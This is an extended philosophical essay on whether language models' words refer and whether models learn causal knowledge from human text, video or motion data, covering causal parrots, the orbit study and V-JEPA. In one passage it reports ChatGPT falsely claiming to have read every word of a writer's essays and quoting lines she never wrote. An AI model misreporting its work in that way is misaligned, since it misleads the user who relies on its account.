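| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high means "true" | If low means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low, high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

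The circuit computes "and" if high voltage means "true", but "or" if low voltage does, because the output is then true whenever at least one input is. Nothing in the wiring makes either interpretation better than the other.

But an AND-gate has only four cases, while a language model connects "and" with many thousands of other words. Someone who tried to interpret the model's "and" as "or" would have to reinterpret many of those words too. It is harder to say whether a rich enough structure leaves only one sensible interpretation. Well-known results by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the mathematician Max Newman suggest that it does not.

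### Learning from sentences that mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people could learn so much from a chatbot's replies even if the replies are meaningless. In an example they adapt from Putnam, an ant crossing the sand leaves a trail that happens to look like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". The ant has made no claim about bats, but if Sita sees the trail, she will automatically read it as English and think of an animal or a piece of equipment, depending on which comes to mind. She is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that people attribute through this pretence "ersatz meaning", and they think a chatbot's replies have no other kind.

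Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On this view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in the reply. The reader treats the reply as a cooperative speaker's answer and takes "bat" to mean the animal, because only that reading is relevant to the question. If "bat" meant sports equipment, the reply would also be obviously false, and the reader would learn nothing from it. By choosing the animal, the reader gains a true belief about bats. A reader who chose the equipment would have chosen poorly but would not have misunderstood the reply, because it had no meaning of its own.

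This view explains how readers arrive at an interpretation, but not why the interpretation is so often true. If an ant's trail happened to form a sentence about bats, even a charitable reader would learn nothing about bats from it, because an ant is as likely to trace a false sentence as a true one. A chatbot's reply depends on the question and on text written by people who knew about bats, so it carries information about bats, much as tree rings carry information about a tree's age even though the tree means nothing by them.

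Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this. They deny that a chatbot's reply is testimony, which a person gives by telling somebody something, but a reply can be good evidence without being testimony. A language model's output can therefore have ersatz meaning even if the model accurately tracks bats, or a ball and the hand that holds it. The ant is a poor comparison in this respect, because its trail doesn't depend on what is in the window.

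### One vector for every bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the right internal states, partly because of how models encode ambiguous words. They write that the letters of "bat" always produce the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about the mammal or the equipment. An internal state involving that vector couldn't determine which of the two the model's "bat" was about. They say the same of names, since a model has one vector for "Muhammad" although millions of people have that name.

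The vector that enters the network for the word "bat" is the same in every context. Later layers revise it by context, so "bat" can have different activations in passages about caves and cricket. Experiments would have to test whether that difference corresponds to the word's two senses and whether the model uses it.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, investigated both in three models, the largest of which had 32 billion weights. They wrote pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". In all three models, the activations for the two uses moved apart over the early layers, were furthest apart in the middle layers, and then moved partly back together. To check that word order alone didn't explain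 the separation, they also tested one model on pairs like "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where "cat" changes position but not meaning. In the middle layers, the typical distance was 0.55 for words with two unrelated senses and 0.22 for the reordered words.

They then copied the activations from one sentence of a pair into the other and checked the model's ten most likely next words. For words with unrelated senses, only a quarter to a third of the ten matched the sentence that the activations came from when early-layer activations were copied. That share rose to between two thirds and four fifths for the middle layers and about 95% for the late layers.

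The 95% is less impressive than it looks because the last layers feed almost directly into the prediction, so swapping their activations should swap the prediction whatever they encode. The result for the middle layers is more informative. Some of the sentence pairs are also a weak test, such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These models read from left to right, and the same four words come before "bank" in both sentences, so the activations at "bank" must be the same. Any difference that a swap carried over came from a later word. Still, other work supports a similar conclusion. Scott and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues (2025), who measured how well several families of models separate the senses of ambiguous words in English and Chinese, and found that the layer that separates them best varies by family.

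So the fixed input vector doesn't show that a model fails to distinguish the two kinds of bat. A direct test would be to replace the activations for "bat" in the chatbot's reply about flying mammals with those from a reply about cricket. If the model then continued with words about cricket, one internal state rather than the other would explain what it wrote, much as one of Sita's two concepts explains what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still object that the state relates to words like "wing" and "cave", not to animals.

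### The same text in another language

Their English* argument, which comes up in a discussion of Lederman and Mahowald (2024), would support that objection. Lederman and Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier has no intentions. They think a model's sentences similarly get their meaning from the training text, partly because training makes the model sensitive to whether people can understand a sentence.

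Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text were the same, training would plausibly produce identical weights, and the model would give identical replies. They conclude that a model is sensitive to patterns that correlate with meaning, not to meaning itself.

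The argument assumes that people whose words were about different things could have written the same text. That would be difficult, because what people write depends on what they see. Suppose that English* swaps the meanings of "ball" and "feather".

| What somebody sees | English | "Ball" and "feather" swapped | "Fast" and "slowly" swapped as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ball dropping | The ball fell fast | The feather fell fast | The feather fell slowly |
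| A feather drifting down | The feather fell slowly | The ball fell slowly | The ball fell fast |
| A snail on a path | The snail moved slowly | The snail moved slowly | The snail moved fast |

After the first swap, the text repeatedly describes feathers as falling fast, and a model trained on it would learn different weights. Swapping "fast" and "slowly" repairs the sentences about balls and feathers but spoils the one about the snail. "Snail" would then have to mean something quick, which would spoil what people write about shells and lettuce. Word frequency matters too. If people write about balls ten times as often as about feathers, "feather" would be ten times as common as "ball" in English*, when it should be a tenth as common. Each repair requires others, and there is no reason to think that people could learn and use the resulting language.

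The assumption does hold in some cases where the world changes along with the language. In an exact mirror image of our world, people would write the same books, but their "left" would mean what English speakers call right. A model trained on those books would be identical to one trained on ours, so text alone isn't enough to tell which of two worlds with the same structure it describes. But the meanings aren't wildly different, because in the mirror world a kick still makes a ball roll and a dropped ball still falls.

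Holding the text fixed is also a strange way to test whether a model's weights are sensitive to meaning. What people mean affects what they write, which affects the weights. If meaning affects the weights only through the text, fixing the text guarantees that meaning will make no difference. Similarly, a mercury thermometer would appear insensitive to temperature if the mercury were kept from expanding as it warmed.

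People would fail a similar test. On a planet exactly like Earth, a person's double would have the same brain states and say the same things, but the double's word "ball" would refer to the balls on that planet. Nobody infers that people's words mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker's words refer to. A model trained on English likewise has a different history from one trained on English*. Externalist philosophers, who think such a history can settle what a word refers to, would say that the two models' words differ in meaning. To rule this out, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to return to their claim that a word's history counts only for someone with the right intentions, and English* gives that claim no independent support.

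### Whether people meet the standard

Cases involving human speakers also challenge the claim about intentions. Stone and Stojnić imagine a trivia contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but misspeaks and says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The contestant loses the point because the sentence is false, even though they never intended to use the word "rats". In another of their cases, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it to a nurse by mistake, and the nurse tests a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. Stone and Stojnić argue that it would be bizarre to insist that the nurse was under an illusion of meaning.

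Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word's identity depends on which entry the speaker's brain selects from its mental dictionary, an automatic process that can go wrong. This also explains why what Sita said was false, since her brain selected the word for the animal. She intended that word too, so her case can't show whether the intention or the selection mattered. In a slip of the tongue, the speaker intends one word but selects another, and the selection determines which word was said. A language model could select a word in this sense without intending anything, and Stone and Stojnić think the evidence on word senses shows that models do. They don't infer that the chatbot means anything by its sentences.

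Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that someone who makes a slip is still trying to say something in English. Slips would then show only that a speaker needn't intend every word, which leaves open whether words can have meaning without a speaker. This seems fair, though it makes the requirement weaker and vaguer than in the case of the bat.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Searle's distinction. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagined a person who wants to be frozen for several centuries and builds a robot to protect the capsule. Since nobody can foresee every danger, the robot has to find energy, avoid threats and make its own plans. On Searle's view, the robot's plans have only derived intentionality, because someone built it for their own purpose. Dennett answered that people are in the same position. Natural selection shaped human brains because they helped genes to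 survive, so if serving an earlier purpose makes the robot's intentionality derived, human intentionality is derived too. On Dennett's argument, being derived doesn't make human intentionality less real or make it depend on a reader's interpretation.

A defender of Searle can say that human thoughts don't derive their meaning from natural selection, because natural selection has no purposes. But then the meaning of human thoughts arose from a process that has no meaning itself, and it is no longer obvious that training couldn't also give rise to meaning. Dennett's reply doesn't show that training has done so. If a state is about whatever it was selected to track, as with the frog's fly detector, one could argue that pretraining makes a network's states about words only. Training on human feedback weakens that argument, though it is unclear by how much.

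### False according to whom

A chatbot that said a dropped ball rises would be wrong, but if its sentence has no meaning of its own, it isn't clear what makes it wrong. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, raise this problem for Bender and Koller. If "Peano taught in Bologna" refers to nothing when a model produces it, it is false only because of how people interpret it. Anyone checking the model's claims would be comparing readers' interpretations rather than judging the sentence by the standards of a language. The objection applies equally to Hattiangadi and Schoubye.

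Stone and Stojnić make a similar point using a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to be reading "every word" of them, and quoted lines she had never written. Critics call such behavior hallucination or dishonesty, and both words imply that the chatbot's sentences were claims. If readers supply the meaning, a critic would have to say instead that ChatGPT produced text that English speakers tend to interpret as a false claim. Stone and Stojnić find this way of talking cumbersome, and worry that it leads to the idea that all meaning, including the meaning of what people say, depends on the interpreter.

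The view can survive this objection, but it has to give something up. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation", and readers of English will nearly always agree on what that is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can also blame a company for text that predictably misleads its customers, whether or not the text means anything. Baggio and Murphy reach a similar position. They think that only people can refer to things, and that a model's sentences are true or false only in relation to human judgments. Their proposed solution is that a chatbot's summary can be about electrons, in the sense of having electrons as its subject matter, even though the chatbot can't refer to them.

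The drawback is clearest when the natural interpretation is in doubt. Suppose a chatbot summarises a patient's notes with the sentence "Sita saw Maya after she took the tablets". If a doctor had written it, we could ask the doctor which woman took them. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a chatbot's "she" refers to neither woman, and asking the chatbot would only produce more text to interpret. But a probe might show that the network's activations linked the tablets to Maya, and editing the activations to link them to Sita might change the rest of the summary. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would then have to explain why the chatbot's "she" still didn't refer to Maya.

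## The view that human text already contains the causal knowledge

Someone who thinks a chatbot's sentences are meaningful can still give people most of the credit for what the sentences get right. People dropped things, watched what happened, worked out why and wrote it down. A language model's statement that a dropped ball falls may only repeat what they found. This view concerns where the causal knowledge came from and whether a model could have acquired it without those people. Experiments can test its predictions.

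*Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, by the computer scientists Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022), gave an early version of the argument. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) developed it by comparing two ways of learning that air gets colder with altitude. One is to record the altitude and temperature of many towns and mountainsides, then use a statistical method to infer that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. The other is to read Wikipedia. The readings and the article both exist because of the same physical fact, but a learner who has only the readings still has to work out the cause, while one who reads the article learns what somebody else has already worked out.

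A language model can learn from text that "Does altitude affect temperature?" goes with "yes" in much the same way as it learns that "salt" goes with "pepper". Zečević and colleagues call such a model a "causal parrot", adapting "stochastic parrot", an older nickname for language models. Such a model would also repeat false causal claims, because people write those down too. Zečević and colleagues think this explains why the models they tested were sometimes right about causes and sometimes wrong.

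### How a sentence gets round the theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem seems to rule out learning about interventions from observations alone. Zečević and colleagues see a loophole because an observation can itself be a statement about causes. In their example, countries where people eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head. Hardly anyone thinks that eating chocolate causes the prizes, and a likelier explanation is that wealth increases both.

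They give a simplified version in which three coin tosses settle everything about a country. One can think of the coins as deciding whether it is wealthy, whether its people like chocolate, and whether it has good universities. The country eats a lot of chocolate if it is wealthy and likes chocolate, and it wins many prizes if it is wealthy and has good universities. Then

P(many prizes | much chocolate) = 1/2

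P(many prizes | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4

The first figure is higher because a country that eats a lot of chocolate must be wealthy, so only its universities are still in doubt. Shipping chocolate to a country picked at random doesn't make it wealthy, so its chance of winning many prizes stays at 1/4. Someone with only the statistics on chocolate and prizes couldn't tell whether the second figure was 1/4 or 1/2, but also reading "Wealth explains both" would settle it, because that sentence rules out any effect of chocolate.

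Zečević and colleagues call a process that produces such sentences a "meta" causal model. Reading the text it produces is enough to answer questions about interventions on something else, here chocolate and prizes. This resembles the earlier case of the children who grabbed the flag, except that the text now contains the conclusion as well as the results of people's trials.

So far this shows only how a model could get causal answers from text. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best answer under the training objective. They say that proving this would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the training data, showing that training favours those facts as answers, and showing that models do give them. They consider the first two steps close to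 infeasible and test only the last. This test is weak because a model that had worked out the causes for itself would also give correct answers, so a model's mistakes are more informative than its correct answers.

### Boards, buckets and blocks

Willig and colleagues put 36 questions about everyday physics to three language models available in 2022. *Causal Parrots* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 did best, with 61% right, against 19% for Meta's OPT and 11% for Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. Some questions came in pairs that differed in one physical detail, and GPT-3's answers didn't always change with the detail.

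| Situation | GPT-3's answer | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts a ball on a tilted board above a bucket | The ball ends up in the bucket | It rolls off, probably into the bucket |
| Someone puts a ball on a level board above a bucket | The ball ends up in the bucket | It stays on the board |
| Someone removes the left one of three supports under a block | The block falls to the left | If it falls, it falls to the left |
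| Someone removes the right one of three supports under a block | The block falls to the left | If it falls, it falls to the right |

The second and fourth answers suggest that the first and third did not come from knowledge of what boards and supports do, although they look as if they did. In a causal model of the ball, levelling the board would change where the ball goes. GPT-3 seems to have answered from the general situation in the question, where a ball, a board and a bucket suggest a ball in a bucket.

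The model also answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When the question included the words "what most people say, but in reality", the model correctly answered that they weigh the same. Those words contain no information about metal or feathers, but in human writing they usually come just before a correction.

Zečević and colleagues also built a program that could only repeat stored answers. They took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of common knowledge, and wrote each pair in several wordings, in both the correct and the reversed direction. To answer a question, the program found the most similar stored sentence and copied its label. For one wording of the question of whether driving style affects how much fuel is left, the closest match was the reversed sentence "lack of fuel causes driving", so the program wrongly answered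 no. Still, its answers across six topics were about as accurate as GPT-3's, better on some topics and worse on others. GPT-3's score on that test is therefore no evidence that it did more than repeat what people had written.

These results fit the parrot view well, but the models tested are now very old. GPT-4 later answered about 90% of the physics questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues warn that an earlier version of their paper, which included some of the questions, was already online when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the model may have seen the answers.

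Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. They asked models about causal chains of invented things, such as whether Quab causes Wahrg if Quab causes Blaong and Blaong causes Wahrg. GPT-4 got all six of these questions right, whereas GPT-3 got none. Because the things are invented, GPT-4 can't have recited facts about what they cause.

A defender of the view could answer that GPT-4 learned this form of argument from the countless examples people have written, which is probably true. But a model that can apply the form to things nobody has written about is doing more than repeating causal facts. The defender can still make the broader claim that text supplies both the facts and the ways of combining them, and that the model couldn't have got either by looking at the world.

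### A technology for passing knowledge on

This broader claim fits an account from the social sciences. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Writing lets people use what others have found out, and markets do something similar through prices. If the harvest fails, wheat becomes more expensive and bakers use less of it, even if none of them has heard about the harvest. The price summarises what thousands of people know, though it leaves out most of the detail.

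Farrell and colleagues think that language models combine these functions. The models summarise an enormous amount of human writing and can also rearrange it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies. Someone who asks about a dropped ball would be dealing with the people who have written about dropping things. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, writes on his blog that language models "are not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi (2025)).

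Farrell and colleagues say that people can act on a changing world, build new models of it and revise them as evidence comes in, and that language models lack this ability. They write, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They also expect language models to be most accurate about situations common in the training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. GPT-4's trouble with the cube and the sphere fits that expectation.

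The account explains how a program that has never handled anything can be right about so many things. It is less convincing about what goes on inside the program. Farrell and colleagues say that the models have no conception of truth and falsity because they "simply sample and generate text and images". This is close to the redescription fallacy, since a system might generate text by keeping track of what is true.

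The comparison with markets doesn't settle the question either. A wheat price contains no model of the weather, but some other cultural technologies do contain models. An orrery passes on what astronomers discovered, and its gears also reproduce the motions of the planets. A language model could likewise owe all its causal knowledge to people and still contain a causal model, if training built one as a compact way of summarising what they wrote. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 restatement of the account, argues that people who expect large models to become agents with their own motives have misclassified the technology. That could be right whether or not language models contain causal models, because a system can contain a model without having goals of its own.

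### Learning causes from other people

An obvious reply is that people also get most of their causal knowledge from testimony, such as the knowledge that the Moon causes the tides. Willig and colleagues themselves write that language models behave "much like humans, who simply recall" that a higher altitude means a lower temperature. Farrell and colleagues call the human capacity to learn from the experience of others "arguably the secret of human evolutionary success".

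Most people learned what they understand about cancer, earthquakes and electricity mainly from text. So learning about causes from text doesn't by itself show that a model lacks understanding.

A better defence of the distinction is that a person who reads about altitude and temperature has usually been cold on a hill, and so has some experience to attach the words to. This difference is real, but it can't be what makes the knowledge causal, because people also learn why stars shine without experiencing the inside of a star. Another better defence is that a person could take a thermometer up the hill and check. This is partly a difference in opportunity. Lampinen and colleagues found that agents trained only to imitate an expert's experiments could then do useful experiments of their own.

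Somebody had to make each discovery before anyone could pass it on, so it makes sense to credit people with the discoveries. But we can infer little from that about what a later learner understands. A physics student today may well understand gravity better than Newton did, without having worked any of it out independently.

To find out whether a student has understood something or only memorised it, teachers ask a question that the book doesn't answer. For language models, Willig and colleagues suggest asking for explanations to see whether separate facts form consistent chains. The level board above the bucket is a small test of the same kind, and GPT-3 failed it. Its wrong answer would have counted against it just as much if it had learned from watching balls instead of from text.

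People who hold this view also claim that a network couldn't have acquired causal knowledge without human descriptions. Researchers can test this claim by training a network on motion data alone.

### A network that knew only orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planets. They chose planets because of a famous episode in the history of science. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the sun in an ellipse, and he could predict the planets' positions very accurately. He couldn't explain the ellipses. Decades later Isaac Newton did, with a law for the force between any two bodies:

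F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. Newton's law leads to Kepler's ellipses, and it also applies to tides and cannonballs, which the ellipses do not describe. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also found something like Newton's law.

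They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote each one out as a list of positions at regular intervals. They then trained a network to predict the next entry in the list, without giving it any text about gravity. The network was a transformer, the type used in language models, but with 109 million weights it was far smaller than current ones.

The network's orbit predictions were close to perfect by the usual standard, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet stays where it is. But a model that had learned only Kepler's laws would make the same predictions about orbits as one that had learned Newton's, so this success couldn't show which of them the network resembled.

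Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how the network learned something new. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to choose one. Its tendency to choose some kinds of rule over others, called its inductive bias, reveals what the learner assumes. Someone who thinks in Newton's terms will look for a rule that depends on the system's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies.

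An easier example, which one of the researchers uses in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), is a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay" each time. From the first pad, "right, left" and "stay, stay" both leave the frog where it started. Suppose a listener learns that there is a fly near the frog after "right, left". A listener who keeps track of the pad will also expect a fly after "stay, stay", but one who only remembers sounds may not. Vafa and colleagues repeat this kind of test with many invented facts, checking whether a network gives the same answer when the state is the same and usually gives different answers when the state is different.

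For the orbits, they made 100 small tasks of 100 examples each, in which the right answer was a simple function of the planet's state. They trained a separate copy of the network a little further on each task, then checked its answers on other inputs. The copies often gave similar answers for planets in very different states, and different answers for planets in nearly the same state. Whatever the network relied on to predict orbits didn't carry over to these tasks as knowledge of the state would have.

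### The laws that came out

Vafa and colleagues next tested the network on force directly. They gave it the true force on the planets of our solar system at 1% of the points along their orbits and had it predict the force at the rest, which it did poorly. A very simple program that was given the true state did well with the same examples, so the examples contained enough information.

They also trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems. To find out what law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a computer searches many possible formulas for a short one that fits the numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the network's answers, which they call galaxies.

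| Sample | Recovered law: force is proportional to | Does distance matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁ × m₂ / r² | Yes |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | Yes |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) | No |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) | No |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Yes |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | No |

None of these laws makes physical sense, and no two are alike. Under three of them, the pull on a planet would be the same at any distance from its sun. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the answers of the program that was given the true state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for particular tasks and data, rather than a single law.

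The formulas show that the network's answers didn't follow Newton's law or any other consistent law. But the network doesn't necessarily compute the cosine of a cosine, because a search through sines and cosines will return some formula even if the answers are just bad.

A fair objection to the task is also that an orbit contains hardly any information about the planet's mass, which affects the force, because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a sun. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true values from each test system in the training examples. The masses don't change during an orbit, so the network only had to work out how the force varied with distance. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. Its answers gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which correctly weakens with distance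 but is still the wrong law.

Another limitation is that the test measures what the network can do with new tasks after further training, which doesn't directly show what the original network used to predict orbits. The original network could have relied on something like the planet's state that the further training didn't draw on, and researchers would need to edit its activations to find out. Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests with the board game Othello, where training on lists of moves did help with a new task. A transformer with that training learned to identify which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without it.

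### Why Kepler was enough

The Othello tests also suggest an explanation. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often had pieces of the wrong colour but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, and recovering more would hardly have lowered the training penalty.

The same is true of orbits. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be next week. Knowing the force wouldn't improve the prediction, so training didn't favour a network that had learned it. This confirms the weakness in the argument from prediction. A law is worth learning if it covers many kinds of cases more efficiently than separate rules, and this network was trained on only one kind. Newton had more kinds to explain, and as Vafa puts it in the MIT article, "What Newton offered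 was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks".

Vafa and colleagues cite other work, by Lemos and colleagues (2023), in which a network recovered the law of gravity from orbits. Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design. A learner with the right assumptions could therefore find the law in the positions of the planets, and in this case people supplied those assumptions.

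The orbit study is the best evidence in this section for the view that people supplied the causal knowledge. A network with a huge amount of data, near-perfect predictions and no human descriptions failed to find a law that is in every physics textbook. But the study covers only one small network and one kind of motion, and its data offered unusually few causal clues because it included no interventions, such as someone pushing a planet. Vafa says the question was whether models have so far made the leap from prediction to a world model, not whether they can.

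### The same task for models that have read Newton

If human text contains the causal knowledge, a language model should do better than the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the task to three leading models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet with the sun at the origin, and gave an "outcome" for ten of them. The models had to fill in the rest. The outcomes were the strengths of the gravitational force, but the researchers didn't tell the models this.

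Anyone who thinks of Newton's law can do this with a calculator. In Vafa and colleagues' sample prompt, the outcome at position (−26.06, −7.01) is about 0.00002908. The squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. By Newton's law, this product is the same all along the orbit. At the last position the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome there should be 0.0212 / 657, or about 0.000032.

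The models mostly did badly over five solar systems. The formulas that symbolic regression found in their answers were simpler than those from the orbit network, though Vafa and colleagues note that differences between the two experiments may explain this. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three models, and they could have written it out on request. This looks like the gap between knowing and understanding that Willig and colleagues describe, in which a model can repeat a statement but can't apply it.

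It could also be a smaller failure. A person who saw a column of numbers headed "outcome" might not think of gravity either, and might solve the problem at once after a hint. Vafa and colleagues didn't report a test with such a hint, which would have shown whether the models failed to recall the law or to apply it. Newer models may well do better. Still, the result complicates the view that text contains the causal knowledge, because the language models were trained on plenty of descriptions and, like the orbit network trained on motion alone, could not reliably work out the forces.

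### Balls on video

Orbits are an unusual setting for learning about causes. Video of everyday life is closer to what a child sees, because it shows things falling, colliding and disappearing behind other things, and people constantly interfering with them. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that Meta trained on such video without any text.

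V-JEPA is trained to predict the masked parts of a video. Many video networks predict the missing pixels, but V-JEPA predicts a summary of the missing part, and learns how to make the summaries at the same time. It can therefore leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how every leaf on a tree moves, and keep those it can predict, such as where a rolling ball will be.

The test comes from research on babies, who tend to look longer at events that surprise them. A baby watches two scenes that are alike except that something impossible happens in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. Garrido and colleagues showed V-JEPA pairs of videos like this and measured surprise as the difference between the model's prediction and what came next. The model passed if this difference was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50%.

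V-JEPA scored 98% on one set of videos, and 66% and 62% on two harder sets. Networks trained on as little as 128 hours of video did better than chance on the first set. Garrido and colleagues also compared a slightly smaller V-JEPA with untrained networks on each physical principle separately. These are the results for one of the harder sets.

| Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
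| Things need something to hold them up | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity pulls things down | 75% | 55% |
| Hidden things still exist | 71% | 54% |
| Things move along unbroken paths | 65% | 55% |
| Moving things keep moving | 62% | 54% |
| Things bounce off each other when they collide | No significant gain | |
| Solid things can't pass through each other | No significant gain | |

The first row is similar to the case of the ball and the hand. V-JEPA learned to predict that unsupported objects fall, without any text to learn from. This counts against the view that a network can learn such things only from human descriptions. A network also doesn't need the built-in knowledge of objects that some psychologists think babies have.

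It is unclear how much of this is causal. To register a hovering ball as unexpected, a network only needs to have learned that balls don't hover, which is knowledge of what usually follows what. On collisions, where one ball changes another's motion, V-JEPA showed no clear gain. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model processes too few frames per second to follow them. A better test of a causal model would be to make an unusual change to the scene, such as swapping a light ball for a heavy one just before a collision, and check whether the network's predictions change correctly.

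Garrido and colleagues gave the same videos to two models trained mainly on text that could also process video, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open model called Qwen2-VL. Both did only slightly better than untrained networks. This is some evidence against the view that human text contains the causal knowledge, because these models' training data included far more about falling objects than V-JEPA's did. But they had to say in words which video was impossible, whereas V-JEPA only had to make larger prediction errors on the impossible one. They may have learned the physics but failed to recognize what happened on the screen. A network that predicted pixels also did badly. Garrido and colleagues say that such models might still learn physics, but that this remains difficult even for advanced systems, citing Kang and colleagues (2024) among others.

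Today's commercial video generators look much more capable. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that Google's Veo 3, when prompted with "a basketball bouncing downstairs", can produce a video in which the ball obeys gravity, keeps its momentum and squashes realistically as it lands. This is flawed evidence about learning from motion alone, because the prompt already specifies that the ball bounces and which way it goes. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem with a falling apple, which might fall because the generator has learned how things move or because the prompt describes it falling. A fairer prompt would mention only that someone lets go of a basketball at the top of the stairs.

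*World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video generators capture regularities consistent with physics, such as that objects generally fall, but do not treat physical laws as binding. The difference should show up in unusual conditions. A ten-metre fall takes about 1.4 seconds on Earth, less than half as long as on the Moon. A generator that had learned only what falling usually looks like might draw the Moon's grey landscape and black sky but show a ball falling at Earth speed.

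The survey leaves open whether a system can learn how things work just by watching video, or whether it has to act on them. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) suggests in its title that video may not be enough. Even if that's right, it doesn't follow that causal knowledge has to come from human text. A robot might learn what a push does by pushing balls around, without reading anything.

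## Ways a model's words could refer without a reader

Even if a robot learned about pushes by pushing balls, that would not explain how the word "ball" comes to refer to balls. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated this difficulty by describing a learner trying to pick up Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who looked up the word for a ball would find characters for "round" and "throw", look those up, and find more characters. They could follow definitions for years without learning what any of the words refer to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

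Harnad was writing about older AI programs, which handled symbols by explicit rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models face the same difficulty, because their lists of numbers come from relations among words. They also distinguish the problem from other things called grounding, such as linking a word to a picture in memory or to an entry in a database. A picture in memory doesn't solve the problem by itself, because something still has to make it a picture of a ball and not of an orange. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, thinks the problem remains unsolved, but agrees that only a connection to the things words refer to would solve it.

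In his reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière's *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad says that a person grounds "ball" directly by being able to recognise and handle balls. Definitions can ground other words indirectly if the learner has already grounded enough of the words in them. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define every other word in a dictionary. People blind from birth can learn so much about colour from sighted people in this way because they have plenty of words tied to what they touch, hear and do. A chatbot has no directly grounded words, so its word "ball" is grounded for its readers but not for the chatbot. Harnad thinks that only a model that was also a robot would have a chance of changing this.

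### Words with a history

Harnad makes reference depend on an ability, but people often refer to things they couldn't recognise. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, a student who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

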